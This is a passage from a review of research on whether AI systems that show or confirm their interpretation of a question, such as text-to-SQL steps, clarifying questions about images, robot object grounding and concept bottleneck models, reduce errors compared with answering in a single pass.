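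Most of the 26 participants could also read SQL, so editing it directly was a strong alternative. In the STEPS study, people could look at the SQL but not edit it, and many had never used it. None of Ning and colleagues' aids let people rewrite a step in their own words. The menus could only replace one item with another, so people had to add or remove clauses by hand. The dialogue sometimes made things worse. One participant asked it to change a column in one clause, and it also changed a column in another.

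Ning and colleagues suggest that the result was mainly due to the difficulty of the errors, since earlier evaluations had used simpler ones. How they counted tasks may also have affected the result, because they recorded a task as direct editing if the participant ignored the aid. Experts ignored the aids about half the time, so the direct-editing figures include tasks that experts chose to do without help. The study was also too small to rule out a modest benefit.

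Its results give a rough idea of the possible gain. Suppose a model writes 85% of its queries correctly, about the level the best systems had reached on Spider at the time, and people fix 55% of the rest. Accuracy would rise to about 93% if they left every correct query alone. If they spoiled one correct query in ten, the gain would disappear. The 55% is probably optimistic, because the participants knew they were looking for errors, and Ning and colleagues excluded the cases, fewer than 10% of the total, in which someone moved on without changing the query. Some of those people may not have noticed anything wrong.

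### Does the gain persist with newer models?

The models used in these experiments are now old. EditSQL, which scored 57.6% on Spider, dates from 2019. Hu and colleagues report that the best systems of 2026 exceed 80% on Spider 2.0, a successor with realistic business databases. A person has far fewer mistakes to fix on questions like these.

*QueryGenie* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct comparison with real people and a newer model. The system highlights the phrases in a question that it has matched to columns in the database. If the question mentions "SAT scores", it might show that it will use the average reading, mathematics and writing scores. The person can change these matches, and the system writes no SQL until she confirms them. It then builds the query in small steps, each with an explanation and a result she can inspect.

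Twelve people used QueryGenie and Vanna, a conversational database tool without these checks. Both tools ran on GPT-4o. Participants got 65 of 72 tasks right (90.3%) with QueryGenie and 48 (66.7%) with Vanna, but tasks took an average of 203 seconds with QueryGenie and 130 with Vanna.

This study is the best evidence here that the gain persists with a stronger base model, but it is small and preliminary, was run by the people who built the tool, and reports no statistical test. Vanna is also not a strict single-pass control, because its users can rephrase a question and try again. QueryGenie lets people check the individual steps and their results as well as the initial matches, so the study cannot separate the benefit of confirming an interpretation from the benefit of those later checks.

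Ipeirotis and Zheng's results give some reason to doubt that confirmation reduces errors. They randomly assigned 20 people who knew SQL either to write queries by hand or to use a commercial system based on GPT-4o. The system proposed tables and let the user choose among them, then displayed an editable query that ran only when the user pressed a button. This is close to explicit confirmation, but people using the system answered 46% of the questions correctly, compared with 64% for those who wrote their own queries.

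The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.08), and excluding one session in which the AI system kept timing out narrowed it to 50% against 64%. People who used the AI system were 31% faster, so both groups produced a similar number of correct answers per hour. The study compares AI-written queries with handwritten ones, so it cannot show whether checking improved on what GPT-4o would have produced alone. But it does show that people with the right skills may still accept many wrong answers even when they can see the interpretation first. Of the 65 wrong answers in the AI group, 34 came from queries that ran normally and returned a plausible result.

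Accuracy was 90% with QueryGenie and 46% with the system that Ipeirotis and Zheng tested, although both systems used the same model and were tested on tasks from the same benchmark, BIRD. Different tasks and participants could explain much of the gap. QueryGenie may also have done better because it tied each part of its interpretation to a phrase in the question, while the other system showed a finished SQL query.

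### Questions with more than one meaning

Better models make fewer mistakes when translating questions into queries, but they cannot determine which of several reasonable meanings a person intends. Hu and colleagues point out that most benchmarks hide this problem because their questions are long and carefully specified. They therefore assembled ARCS, a set of 311 tasks based on ambiguous questions about real databases. Before writing its query, a model can ask multiple-choice questions of a simulated user that is given the intended meaning. Each option in these clarifying questions is an interpretation that the user can accept or reject.

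| Model | Correct after asking the simulated user | Correct when told the meaning in advance | Questions for which it found every ambiguity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 29.9% | 56.3% | 14.5% |
| o4-mini | 42.4% | 62.1% | 30.6% |
| GPT-5 | 57.9% | 67.5% | 59.2% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 51.8% | 74.6% | 40.8% |

GPT-6 Sol is better than GPT-5 at writing SQL once it knows what the person means, but it does worse overall because it finds fewer of the ambiguities, so the person has fewer chances to correct its interpretation. The middle column also corresponds to *a* in the error model, the chance of a right answer when the interpretation is right. Even if every interpretation were confirmed correctly, GPT-6 Sol would still get a quarter of these questions wrong when translating the meaning into SQL.

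Asking more questions helps. In a version of the test where o4-mini asked its questions in ordinary conversation, its accuracy was 31.5% when the simulated user would answer only one question, 39.6% with three and 43.7% with no limit. The comparison does not include a score for answering without asking any questions.

The benefit for real people might be smaller than these figures suggest. Where a phrase has a fixed set of meanings, Hu and colleagues pick the simulated user's intended meaning at random. Real people presumably intend the most obvious meaning more often than not, so a single guess would succeed more often. A system can also avoid asking by, for example, returning both gross and net revenue in the same table, which Hu and colleagues count as correct.

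Another benchmark suggests that current models make good use of the replies they get. *ABISS* (Sullutrone, Sala and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models, nine of them open-source, with simulated users. When a model asked about an ambiguity and received a relevant reply, the accuracy of its SQL was on average within three percentage points of its accuracy when it knew the meaning in advance. Most of the lost accuracy came from questions that the models answered without asking for clarification. They treated about half of the ambiguous questions as clear, and a model that notices an ambiguity may still not ask about it. Language models wrote the benchmark's questions, and two experts who checked a sample found that the reference SQL was correct in 83% of cases, so small differences in accuracy may not mean much.

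Interaction is less effective when the task itself is hard. *BIRD-INTERACT* (Huo, Xu and colleagues, 2025) added about four ambiguities on average, and a follow-up request, to each of 600 database tasks. GPT-5 completed 8.67% of the tasks in a structured conversation and 17.00% when it could choose whether to question the simulated user or explore the database. Several models did better with more opportunities to interact, but success rates remained low.

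Huo and colleagues also found that when a language model simulates the user, it can reveal parts of the correct query that the system did not ask about, which makes an interactive system look better than it is. To prevent this, their simulated user first sorts each question into one of three categories: a known ambiguity, another reasonable request for detail, or an improper request such as asking for the answer. It then writes a reply based on the relevant part of the correct query. Hu and colleagues noticed the same problem in their early tests and adopted a similar two-stage method.

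Such controls stop the simulated user from saying too much, but they don't make it misunderstand a question or choose the wrong option, as students using IQA sometimes did. *Interactive Text-to-SQL via Expected Information Gain for Disambiguation* (2025), which proposes another way to choose informative questions, leaves testing incorrect or ambiguous replies to future work. The results for the newest models therefore all depend on unusually reliable users. The studies that measured accuracy with real people used GPT-4o or older models, and among those that used GPT-4o, only Chen and colleagues' study had anything like a single-pass control.

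 On this evidence, the gain probably persists for ambiguous questions and shrinks for clear ones, where a current model leaves less to correct.

### Questions answered from text

There is less evidence for questions about ordinary text. A system that answers from documents does not have to write a formal query that it could show as its interpretation, but it can still describe how it understood the question. *PleaSQLarify* notes that the meanings of an open question often differ in a few respects, such as the entity, the time or the place. If a user asks "Who won the World Cup final?", the system could say that it takes this to mean the 2022 men's football tournament and wait for a correction.

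Clarification seems to help such systems find relevant material. *Clarification Is Not Enough* (2026), a study of question answering over several turns, cites 2019 experiments by Aliannejadi and colleagues in which clarifying questions improved search results. But it identifies answering after the clarification as the remaining bottleneck. Even after a system has confirmed which World Cup the person means, it can choose a poor source or misread a good one, whereas a confirmed SQL query determines the answer.

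In the error model, this lowers *a*, so each correction raises accuracy less. In the earlier example with *q* = 0.80, the person's check raised the share of right interpretations from 80% to 88%, and accuracy rose by 6.8 percentage points. If the system could answer only 60% of correctly interpreted questions, instead of 95%, the same check would raise accuracy by 4 points.

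## Does it reduce errors with images, speech and gestures?

A system that answers questions about a picture can misinterpret the question, the picture, or both. Some systems confirm the question's meaning with the user before answering, while others list what they detected in the picture and let the user correct the list. Users know what they meant to ask but may be no better than the system at reading an X-ray, so confirming the question could reduce errors even when correcting the list does not.

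### Ambiguous questions about pictures

Collections of questions about pictures contain many ambiguous ones, but they don't record what the writers meant, so a simulated user couldn't tell whether a system had understood. Jian, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Ask*, avoided this problem by taking clear questions with known answers and having GPT-4 rewrite them to be ambiguous. They called the resulting benchmark ClearVQA.

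GPT-4 blurred the questions in three ways. Sometimes it replaced a specific phrase with a vague one, so a question about the material of some umbrellas became a question about what "them" was made of. Sometimes it left out part of what the person wanted to know, so "Why would we suspect that these bears are male and female?" became a question about why the bears were "different". Sometimes it introduced a spelling mistake, such as "bush" for "bus". For each blurred question, GPT-4 also wrote an ideal reply, such as "Are you referring to these colorful umbrellas in the picture?" Twelve volunteers checked the test questions and rejected about a fifth of them, mostly because nobody would plausibly ask them. The final test set has 4,025 questions.

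Each of the system's replies offers a single interpretation for the user to approve. Jian and colleagues call these replies clarification questions, but they are closer to explicit confirmation as defined here.

Models that take both pictures and text learn mainly to answer, so they seldom ask questions. Jian and colleagues retrained two versions of one such model, LLaVA-1.5, in two stages. The models first imitated examples in which the system checked with the user what an ambiguous question meant and answered clear questions directly. They then learned from pairs of replies in which the reply that followed this pattern was treated as the better one.

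In the test, GPT-4 played the user. It compared the model's check with the ideal one and replied "yes" if they meant the same thing and "no" otherwise. After three failed attempts, the software discarded the exchange and the model answered directly. The scores below run from 0 to 100, and an answer scores higher if more human annotators agreed with it.

| Model | Questions | Answering directly | With the exchange |
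|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller (7 billion parameters) | Blurred by GPT-4 | 30.87 | 34.98 |
| Larger (13 billion parameters) | Blurred by GPT-4 | 31.61 | 37.92 |
| Smaller | Written by people | 33.74 | 36.91 |
| Larger | Written by people | 35.25 | 39.67 |

Jian and colleagues tested whether the exchange helped only by giving the model more text. They replaced it with a description of the picture followed by an automatic "yes". The larger model then scored 33.33, so most of its gain came from the exchange itself.

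The gain is modest partly because the model often failed to ask. On an equal mix of ambiguous and clear questions, the larger model asked about 54% of the ambiguous ones. Its precision of 94% implies that it also asked about 3% to 4% of the clear ones. GPT-4o, which had no special training for this, asked about 44% of the ambiguous questions and, by the same calculation, about 19% of the clear ones.

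The models also seldom came up with a really new reading after being told "no", as Jian and colleagues observe, and most of the improvement came from the first attempt. A real person would probably say "no, I mean the bus", which would help much more, so the simulated user may understate the benefit of confirmation. But it also overstates the benefit, because GPT-4 was given the intended meaning, whereas real users may have to work out what they want. The 400 questions written by people don't remove this problem, since GPT-4 still supplied the replies.

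### Finding the object a person means

A robot that fetches things faces a similar problem when someone says "Get the apple" and there are two apples on the table. Roboticists call the task *interactive visual grounding*, where "grounding" means linking words to part of an image, not the conversational process that Clark and Brennan described. *CLUE* (Abrini and Chetouani, 2026) presents a system that asks which object the person means before it marks one.

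CLUE decides whether to ask a question based on how its model connects the words to the picture. The model divides the picture into a grid of 32 by 32 patches and, at each layer, gives every patch a weight for each word of the instruction. If two apples are in view, the weights for "the apple" peak over both, while those for "the red apple" peak over one. A small network uses these weights to estimate the chance that the instruction is ambiguous. If the chance is high, the system asks a question, adds the reply to the conversation and checks again. Otherwise it outputs the coordinates of a box around the object.

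Abrini and Chetouani added this detector because a model trained only on the usual data learns to ask even when the instruction is clear. Every conversation in that data, a large collection of dialogues about objects in pictures called InViG, includes at least one question. They tested the detector on 100 real photographs, each with one ambiguous and one clear instruction. It caught 87% of the ambiguous instructions, but its precision of 68% implies that it also flagged about 41% of the clear ones. A variant that generated "yes" or "no" without using the map caught 88% and wrongly flagged about 23%. CLUE therefore tends to ask too often, unlike the ClearVQA models, which ask too rarely.

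Abrini and Chetouani tested whether CLUE finds the right object by giving it complete, prerecorded conversations between two people. After reading each conversation, CLUE drew a box, which counted as correct if it overlapped enough with the true one. It succeeded in 75.66% of cases, compared with 71.2% for TiO, an earlier model trained on the same data. They do not give a score for the first instruction alone, so the experiment can't show how much the questions helped. CLUE marked the wrong place about a quarter of the time even after one person had finished explaining to the other which object they meant, so *a* in the error model is only about 0.76.

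The box could serve as a further check, because a person could see at a glance if it surrounds the wrong apple and say so before the robot's arm moves. That might catch many of the remaining errors, but CLUE stops after drawing the box.

### Models that list what they have seen

CLUE and the ClearVQA models ask about the person's words. A *concept bottleneck model*, such as the knee X-ray classifier that Koh and colleagues built, instead exposes its reading of the picture. If *x* is the picture, ĉ the list of named features that the model predicts and ŷ the label that it predicts from those features alone, the two steps are

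ĉ = g(*x*) and ŷ = f(ĉ).

A person who sees that a bird classifier got the wing colour wrong can correct that entry in ĉ, and the model then predicts the species again. This is most useful when the features are easier to judge than the label, as with birds, where many more people can recognise a red wing than can tell 200 species apart.

Koh and colleagues tested the idea on about 36,000 knee X-rays and about 12,000 photographs of birds. The X-ray models predicted ten clinical features and then arthritis severity on a four-level scale. The bird models predicted 112 features and then one of 200 species.

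Requiring a model to base its answer on named features can make it less accurate before any corrections. With the X-rays, the bottleneck models were no worse, with a typical error of 0.42 to 0.44 grades, compared with 0.44 without the bottleneck. With the birds, an ordinary model misidentified 17.5% of the photographs, while the bottleneck models misidentified between 19.9% and 24.3%. Corrections to the bird models therefore have to offset these extra errors before they improve on a single-pass system.

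In the original experiments, where a program supplied the true values, correcting two features reduced the typical X-ray error from more than 0.4 grades to about 0.3. The bird models also improved substantially, but only after the program had corrected several groups of features, such as all the wing colours. It chose the groups at random, so many of its corrections were probably irrelevant to the particular bird.

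The "true" X-ray features came mostly from a single radiologist's reading. Koh and colleagues therefore suggest that one radiologist working with such a model might do better than either alone, though they say only studies with people could settle this. The bird corrections are less realistic. To clean up noisy data, the researchers gave every bird of a species the same features, so if most crows had black wings, all crows were labeled as having them. This means a correction could describe the typical member of the species instead of the bird in the photograph, which gives the model information about the species it is supposed to identify.

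#### How training affects corrections

How much a correction helps also depends on how the model learned. In *independent* training, the second step learns from the true features and never sees the first step's mistakes. In *joint* training, both steps learn together by minimising

error in the label + λ × error in the features,

where λ sets how much the features matter. When λ is very small, the model can use the slot named "bone spurs" for whatever helps it predict the grade, whether or not that has much to do with bone spurs. This is why the true values slightly raised the error of one X-ray model, which had λ = 0.01: its second step had learned to expect something else in those slots.

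On the X-rays, independent training gave the lowest error once the program had corrected all ten features, but it did slightly worse than the other methods without corrections. A developer therefore has to guess how often users will make corrections before deciding how to train the model. Koh and colleagues also found that corrections helped less when the second step was a simple linear formula, and they could not explain why.

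### Larger models, with labels in place of people

*Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (Shi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) applied the approach to ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Its features are 4,751 short phrases that a language model suggested. The system scores both the photograph and each class name on these phrases, then picks the class whose scores best match the photograph's. In one example, it misclassified a barber chair as a barbershop because it had given a high score to "a sign that says barbershop", although the picture contained no such sign.

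Corrections raised the system's accuracy on 50,000 test photographs from 81.74% to 87.06%. A program made these corrections, not a person. It increased the score of every feature marked as present in the dataset's labels, which an object detector had generated. The size of the increase made a large difference to the result.

| Change to the features | Accuracy | Wrong answers fixed | Right answers spoiled |
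|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.74% | – | – |
| Small increase | 87.06% | 41.08% | 2.67% |
| Increase twice as large | 84.69% | 51.06% | 7.80% |
| Increase four times as large | 77.26% | 52.81% | 17.28% |
| All scores replaced by the labels | 49.41% | 45.71% | 49.76% |

The last two columns correspond to *dr* and *f*, but they count final answers instead of interpretations. With the small increase, the break-even point is about 0.94, well above the system's starting accuracy of 0.82. With the largest increase, it is about 0.75, so the corrections do harm. The labels are the same in every row, so the damage comes from how the system applies a correction. Replacing all the scores discards how strongly each feature is present and treats everything the detector missed as absent.

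The labels may also have revealed the answer. For each training photograph, Shi and colleagues asked the detector to look only for features that the language model had associated with the photograph's true class. If they did the same for the test photographs, the labels strongly hint at the class. Another of their results suggests that this matters. When they deleted every feature they had not asked the detector about, without correcting anything else, the accuracy of an almost identical model rose from 81.91% to 86.46%, which is most of the improvement that the corrections achieved.

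Shi and colleagues ran a control with scrambled labels, and accuracy fell slightly, to 81.08%. This shows that the content of the labels matters, but scrambling would also remove any hint about the class, so the control can't distinguish between the two explanations.

In *Caption Bottleneck Models*, Cagliyan, Ozdemir and colleagues (2026) replace the list of features with ordinary prose. One model describes the picture in several captions, a program removes any class names, and a second model predicts the class from the captions alone. Captions are an appealing form of intermediate interpretation because anyone who can read and type can check and edit them.

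Their test of "human intervention" did not involve people either. A program took photographs from the 20 classes that the system most often got wrong and added one phrase to each caption. Accuracy rose by 12.2 to 13.8 percentage points on three datasets, for example from 41.7% to 55.5% on the bird photographs. But the program chose the phrase most typical of the correct class, whether or not it described the photograph. A person would need to know the answer already to make the same edit. Cagliyan and colleagues show that the second model responds to changes in the caption, which confirmation requires, but not that a reader would make the right changes.

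### What happened when people made the corrections

Furby and colleagues ran the most informative test, because real people decided what to change. One study was with skin specialists and the other was with people playing blackjack.

In the first study, 12 doctors, consultants and trainees with expertise in dermatology each diagnosed ten skin images as either malignant melanoma or seborrhoeic keratosis, a harmless growth. A concept bottleneck model offered a second opinion. It predicted 22 clinical features, such as "plaque" and "scale", and used them to predict whether the growth was malignant. The model correctly diagnosed 88% of its full test set but only seven of the ten images in the study. Participants could move a slider for any feature, and the model's diagnosis updated at once. Half of them also saw heat maps showing which parts of the image had influenced each predicted feature.

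In the second study, 104 people, mostly university staff and students, each played 15 games of blackjack, the first without help. The model read features such as the player's total and the dealer's first card from a picture of the cards, then recommended the best move according to a published strategy guide. Half the participants had a model that recommended the right move 98.9% of the time in testing. The others had a model that was right 81.3% of the time, because the researchers had trained it on a deck with differently styled aces and sevens. Within each half, one group saw only the recommended move, one also saw the features, one could change the features with sliders, and one had sliders and heat maps.

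#### Effects on the model's answers

The skin specialists' changes mostly lowered the model's accuracy, although it stayed close to its original level when they changed three or fewer features. The accurate blackjack model's accuracy fell slightly after the first changes and then sharply, while the inaccurate model's accuracy held steady or rose.

The blackjack results are what the break-even condition predicts. The accurate model read 99.8% of the features correctly, so there was almost nothing to fix. If people notice and repair 48% of mistakes, as in the earlier invented example, they introduce more errors than they fix once they spoil more than about one correct feature in 1,000. The inaccurate model read 96.4% of the features correctly, so the limit is higher, at about 18 in 1,000.

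The skin results need another explanation, because there were plenty of mistakes to fix and the specialists' changes generally made the features more accurate or left them about as accurate as before. The diagnoses still did not improve. The break-even condition assumes that a better interpretation leads to a better answer, which apparently was not true for this model. Only 14 of the specialists' 93 changes altered its diagnosis. Furby and colleagues suggest that the model relied on different features than doctors do. If so, a doctor who corrected the features she considered most telling could have little effect on the diagnosis or make it worse.

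None of these results is precise, because a few unusual choices could have changed them. Seven of the 12 specialists used the sliders, and their changes affected 32 of the 120 diagnoses. In the blackjack study, 23 of the 52 people who had sliders used them. The reported averages imply that they used them in about 20 positions with the accurate model and 40 with the inaccurate one.

People made many of the changes to see how the model would react, not to correct it. Furby and colleagues counted a change as a correction only if the person moved a slider once and left it near one end. By that rule, 48 of the specialists' 93 changes were corrections. In the blackjack study, 72 of 159 changes were corrections with the inaccurate model, compared with 11 of 84 with the accurate one. The sharp drop in the accurate model's performance is therefore weak evidence of how often people wrongly "correct"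 a right interpretation when they are trying to get an answer. A product could avoid this problem by letting users try out changes separately from confirming them.

#### Effects on people's own decisions

Participants were free to ignore the model, so the accuracy of their own choices matters too. In blackjack, people chose the recommended strategy 74.4% of the time without the model. Their results with the model were as follows.

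| What participants had | Accurate model | Inaccurate model |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended move only | 84.6% | 78.1% |
| Move and features | 91.0% | 81.4% |
| Move, features and sliders; did not use them | 86.6% | 75.7% |
| Move, features and sliders; used them | 83.8% | 84.3% |
| The same with heat maps; did not use sliders | 83.4% | 83.5% |
| The same with heat maps; used sliders | 83.4% | 86.6% |

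Seeing the features helped (p = 0.042). With the inaccurate model, people who used the sliders also did better than those who didn't, but across both models the benefit of using them was not statistically significant (p = 0.195). Participants chose whether to use the sliders, so those who did may have been more attentive players. Skin specialists who used the sliders were right 78.6% of the time, compared with 78.0% for those who didn't (p = 0.46).

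With the accurate model, the group that could see the features but not change them did best. This could be chance, since each of the eight groups had only about 13 people. But it fits the idea that much of the benefit comes from reading the interpretation. A player who notices that the model has misread an ace can ignore its advice without correcting the feature first.

The specialists' behaviour is consistent with this. In the 32 cases where they used the sliders, they agreed with the model's original diagnosis 66% of the time, close to its 70% accuracy on those images. In the other cases they agreed 82% of the time. Working with the features may have made them more sceptical, or they may have used the sliders because they already had doubts.

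Furby and colleagues also describe a more encouraging 2023 experiment by Mysore and colleagues, with a system that recommends documents. Users could edit the concepts in a profile that the system had partly generated, and their edits improved the accuracy of its recommendations by 20% to 47%. One likely reason for the difference is that these users were correcting a description of their own interests and, like the diner who was paying for her brother, were best placed to say what was wrong.

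### Telling a model where to look

Users can also correct a model's reading of a picture by showing it which part matters. Alipour, Schulze and colleagues (2020), in *A Study on Multimodal and Interactive Explanations for Visual Question Answering*, built a system that displays a heat map of the areas it relied on. If the user draws a new map, the system strengthens the image features in the highlighted areas, weakens the rest, and answers again.

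Users saw the first answer before they drew anything, so this is not quite confirmation. They tried to correct the answer if it was wrong but, unlike most people who use such a system, they also tried to make the model change it if it was right. The study had 90 participants, 15 of whom could edit the maps, and it mainly measured how well participants predicted whether the model would answer correctly. Those who saw explanations of any kind predicted better overall, though the improvement was statistically significant only for questions that the model got wrong. This suggests that heat maps and similar aids can help people anticipate mistakes, but it doesn't show whether redrawing a map gives better answers.

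A later experiment did measure accuracy and found no benefit. Furby and colleagues report that Nguyen and colleagues (2024) asked people to label images with a model's help. People who could choose which parts of the image the model focused on were right 72.68% of the time, compared with 73.57% for those who saw fixed predictions. Highlighting an area may give the model too little information to help. For example, circling a bird's wing tells the model where to look, but not that the wing is black.

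### Speech and gestures

For speech and gestures, the evidence on error rates is thinner. None of the experiments above compares explicit, implicit and no confirmation of a spoken command, and Zhang and colleagues' robot study is mainly about effort. Abrini and Chetouani mention earlier robots that combined pointing with spoken dialogue, and they credit a 2019 study by Thomason and colleagues with showing that a robot's clarification questions helped it link words to objects. That finding supports asking, but it doesn't show whether the robot should wait for an answer or announce its choice and continue.

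The error model can at least show what such a comparison would need to measure. Suppose a telephone service recognises 85% of city names correctly (an invented figure). It could ask "You want to go to Boston. Is that right?", or ask "What day do you want to travel to Boston?" and let the caller object if the city is wrong.

| Strategy | Detection rate | Repair rate | False correction rate | Wrong city after the check | Extra exchanges for five items, if all are right |
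|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No confirmation | – | – | – | 15.0% | 0 |
| Implicit | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.5% | 8.7% | 0 |
| Explicit | 0.90 | 0.85 | 1.0% | 4.4% | 5 |

The detection rate is lower for implicit confirmation because the caller has to ignore a new question to object to the city. A real comparison could turn out differently, especially if callers stop listening to long strings of questions.

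A spoken correction can be misrecognised, unlike a typed one, because it passes through the same recogniser that made the original mistake. If the service misheard "Austin" as "Boston" because of the caller's accent or a poor line, it may well do so again. With a repair rate of 0.40, explicit confirmation would leave 10.5% of the cities wrong, more than the implicit version in the table. The service could avoid repeating the mistake by offering a short list of similar names or asking the caller to key in the first few letters.

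Pointing has the same weakness. If a robot cannot tell which of two neighbouring cups a person is pointing at, a second gesture from the same spot will probably be just as unclear. The robot can easily show its interpretation, for example by shining a light on one of the cups, and the person will know immediately whether it is right. But to correct the robot she may need words, such as "the blue one", which add information the gesture lacked.

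## Which ways of showing an interpretation help people spot a mistake?

Suppose that in December 2026 a sales manager types "show our best customers last year". She wants the ten customers who spent the most, after refunds, in the firm's last financial year (April 2025 to March 2026). The system instead drafts a query that adds up order totals before refunds from January to December 2025, so both the measure of "best" and the year are wrong. Whether she notices depends partly on how the system presents its interpretation.

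| Form | What she sees | What it exposes | What it hides |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-sentence restatement | "Your ten biggest customers by sales in 2025." | The calendar year, if she reads carefully | The treatment of refunds |
| Yes-or-no question | "By 'last year', do you mean January to December 2025?" | The wrong year | Anything the system doesn't ask about, such as refunds |
| Choice among interpretations | "Rank customers by sales before refunds, sales after refunds, or number of orders?" | The treatment of refunds | The wrong year, and any meaning missing from the list |
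| Editable steps | "Keep orders from January to December 2025. Add up each customer's order totals. Return the ten highest." | The wrong year | The refunds, unless she notices that no step subtracts them |
| Links from words to data | "Best" lights up the "order total" column | Which column the system used | Data it ignored, such as a separate table of refunds |
| Diagram | Boxes for orders, date filter, sum and top ten, joined by arrows | That no refunds feed into the sum | The dates, unless she opens the filter box |

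The experiments below each compare only a few of these forms, on different tasks, so their results can't be used to rank all six. In some of them, people judged finished work. Those results are evidence about the detection rate, but not about whether people can then correct an interpretation and get a better answer.

### How a fluent restatement can fail

A restatement is quick to read, and a language model can write one for almost any request. But it reads just as smoothly when the interpretation is wrong. According to *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?* (2026), the most important failure in database questions is a valid query that answers a different question, with the result presented as confidently as a right answer. The model picks the wrong column, relationship or definition and then does the arithmetic correctly. It rarely invents the number.

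A restatement can fail by repeating the ambiguous words. "I'll find your top customers from last year" fits both the calendar year and the financial year, so the manager can't tell from it whether the model has chosen the wrong one. A useful test is whether the restatement would be false under another reasonable interpretation. "Orders placed from 1 January to 31 December 2025" passes because it would be false if the model were using a different financial year.

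*Just Like This* (2026) presents a gesture-based system that avoids this problem. A person moves a hand to demonstrate how a 3D object should behave. A ribbon traces the movement that the system captured, and an animated preview shows the behaviour that it inferred. The system could capture the movement accurately but infer the wrong behaviour, and only the preview would show the mistake. Repeating the manager's words back to her is like showing only the ribbon, because it shows what the system received but not how it interpreted it.

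A restatement can also leave out the doubtful assumption. "Your ten biggest customers by sales in 2025" specifies the year but not how refunds are treated. One sentence can't cover every assumption. For example, the question about revenue by nation in Hu and colleagues' benchmark had 32 readings. The system has to choose which assumptions to state, and it is likely to omit those it hasn't identified as doubtful.

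Software can detect some omissions. *Text-to-SQL Domain Adaptation via Human-LLM Collaborative Data Annotation* (2025) describes SQLSynth, a tool that matches each phrase of a question to a step in an explanation of the query. Words that match no step turn red. The tool is for people who prepare training data, and the red text marks words they might delete. The same highlighting could warn the manager if the system had ignored "last year". It wouldn't help with the refunds, because her request doesn't mention them.

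A restatement can misdescribe what the system will do. If it reads "ranked by sales after refunds" but the query adds up totals before refunds, the manager will approve the description even though the query is wrong. This is a particular risk when a model writes the description from the request instead of from the query. *What It Wants Me To Say* (2023) proposes a tool for spreadsheet users that generates code, then systematically translates that code into an editable example of how to ask for the same action.

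In *Value-grounded schema-graph reasoning for auditable Text-to-SQL in electronic medical records*, Qiu, Xu and colleagues (2026) distinguish three properties of an explanation. An explanation is consistent if it matches the final query, factual if the evidence supports it, and faithful if it reflects how the system reached its answer. A step-by-step account can sound plausible without being faithful.

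In their system, each step pairs a sentence with a fragment of the query. A program can then check that every table, column, value and calculation in the query appears in some step, and that the query contains everything the steps declare. This would catch a filter that no step declares. But it could miss a sentence that misdescribes its fragment, and it would pass a wrong query that matches its steps. After writing the query, the system can also replace a value with a similar one from the database, so a safe display would have to show the replacement.

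Making an explanation more fluent can make it less faithful to the query. SQLSynth generates explanations using the fixed translation rules of STEPS, which leave little room for error, but then uses a language model to paraphrase them so that they sound more natural. The paraphrasing could introduce mistakes that the rules alone would not.

### Choosing among interpretations

A yes-or-no question states the system's interpretation of one point, which is easier to judge than a whole sentence. But if the manager answers "no" to the calendar year, it's still unclear whether she means the financial year or the past twelve months. A list of options lets her reject one interpretation and choose another in a single reply. It can also show her a distinction she hadn't thought to specify, such as the one between sales before and after refunds.

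In *Choose, Don't Label*, Barnaby, Ding and colleagues (2026) tested multiple-choice questions with Socrates, a tool that works out what program a person wants. Suppose Alice blurs every face but her own in one photograph and wants the same done to the rest of her collection. Her example also fits a program that blurs everyone who isn't smiling, or one that blurs everyone who isn't blonde. Socrates describes an imaginary photograph for which the three programs would give different results and asks which faces should stay clear. Alice can choose only her own face, hers and a smiling dark-haired person's, hers and an unsmiling blonde person's, or "none of the above".

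To choose a question, Socrates looks for a situation that separates many of the candidate programs. It then groups the programs by what they would do and writes up to four options, so that each program fits exactly one. If *H* is the set of candidates and *H<sub>i</sub>* the group that fits option *i*, the question's power is

1 − max<sub>i</sub> |*H<sub>i</sub>*| / |*H*|,

which is the share of candidates that even the least helpful answer would eliminate. Socrates weighs this against the complexity of the wording. In the manager's case, three measures of "best" and two meanings of "last year" give six candidates. Asking about the year eliminates half of them, while asking about the measure eliminates two thirds.

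Eighteen computer science students answered these questions and, for comparison, input-output questions. For an input-output question, they had to produce the right result for a given example, such as by filling in an output table by hand or selecting every object in a photograph that met some condition.

| Type of task | Multiple-choice answers correct | Input-output answers correct |
|---|---|---|
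| Rearranging tables | 93.8% | 86.7% |
| Restructuring nested data | 77.8% | 54.1% |
| Editing images | 88.2% | 57.9% |
| Searching images | 92.3% | 57.8% |
| Overall | 88.5% | 64.1% |

The overall difference in accuracy was statistically significant. Multiple-choice questions took 48.2 seconds on average and input-output questions took 55.9, but the difference in time was significant only for tables, where people had to type out their answers.

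Some of the gain came from sparing people clerical work. One student miscounted messages while filling in a table, and others missed a small, partly hidden bicycle in the background of a photograph. The study shows that choosing a described behaviour is more reliable than working out an example, but it doesn't show that a list of options works better than a clear restatement. The students had a written description of the task, so they knew what the program was supposed to do. A manager who hasn't decided whether refunds matter might find the choice harder.

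Barnaby and colleagues report that Socrates found the right program in all 157 of their benchmark tasks, but the right program was always among the candidates, and a program that was always correct answered the questions in place of a user. When a person answers a question wrongly, the program they want is eliminated. Socrates needed about four questions per task, so if each answer had an independent 88.5% chance of being right, all four would be right in about 61% of tasks. The true figure is probably higher, because mistakes tend to cluster on hard tasks. At 64.1% per answer, the same calculation gives 17%.

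A list can also leave out the meaning the person intended. *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (2025) had a model give several interpretations of a question, each with its own answer. On Ambrosia, a benchmark of ambiguous database questions, this covered all the intended meanings more often than listing answers alone, but in only 74.1% of cases. If the manager's list left out sales after refunds, she might choose the closest option, so a list needs a way to reject every option and explain why.

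### Editable steps and links to the data

Steps can cover more of an interpretation than a single question, and they show where a mistake lies. *SQLucid* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2024) adds two aids to the editable steps of STEPS. When the user points at the name of a table or column in a step, SQLucid opens that table and highlights the data. When she clicks a step's number, it runs the query up to that step and shows the result.

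In their worked example, a social scientist asks which airport had the most flights to the most popular destination in the first quarter of 2022. One step reads "Keep the records where month is January." She can see that the system interpreted "the first quarter" as January and that no step restricts the year. She changes the month to "between January and March" and adds a step for 2022. The sales manager could correct her dates in the same way. If she didn't know what "order total" meant, she could point at it to see the column, but this wouldn't show her a refunds table that the query never used.

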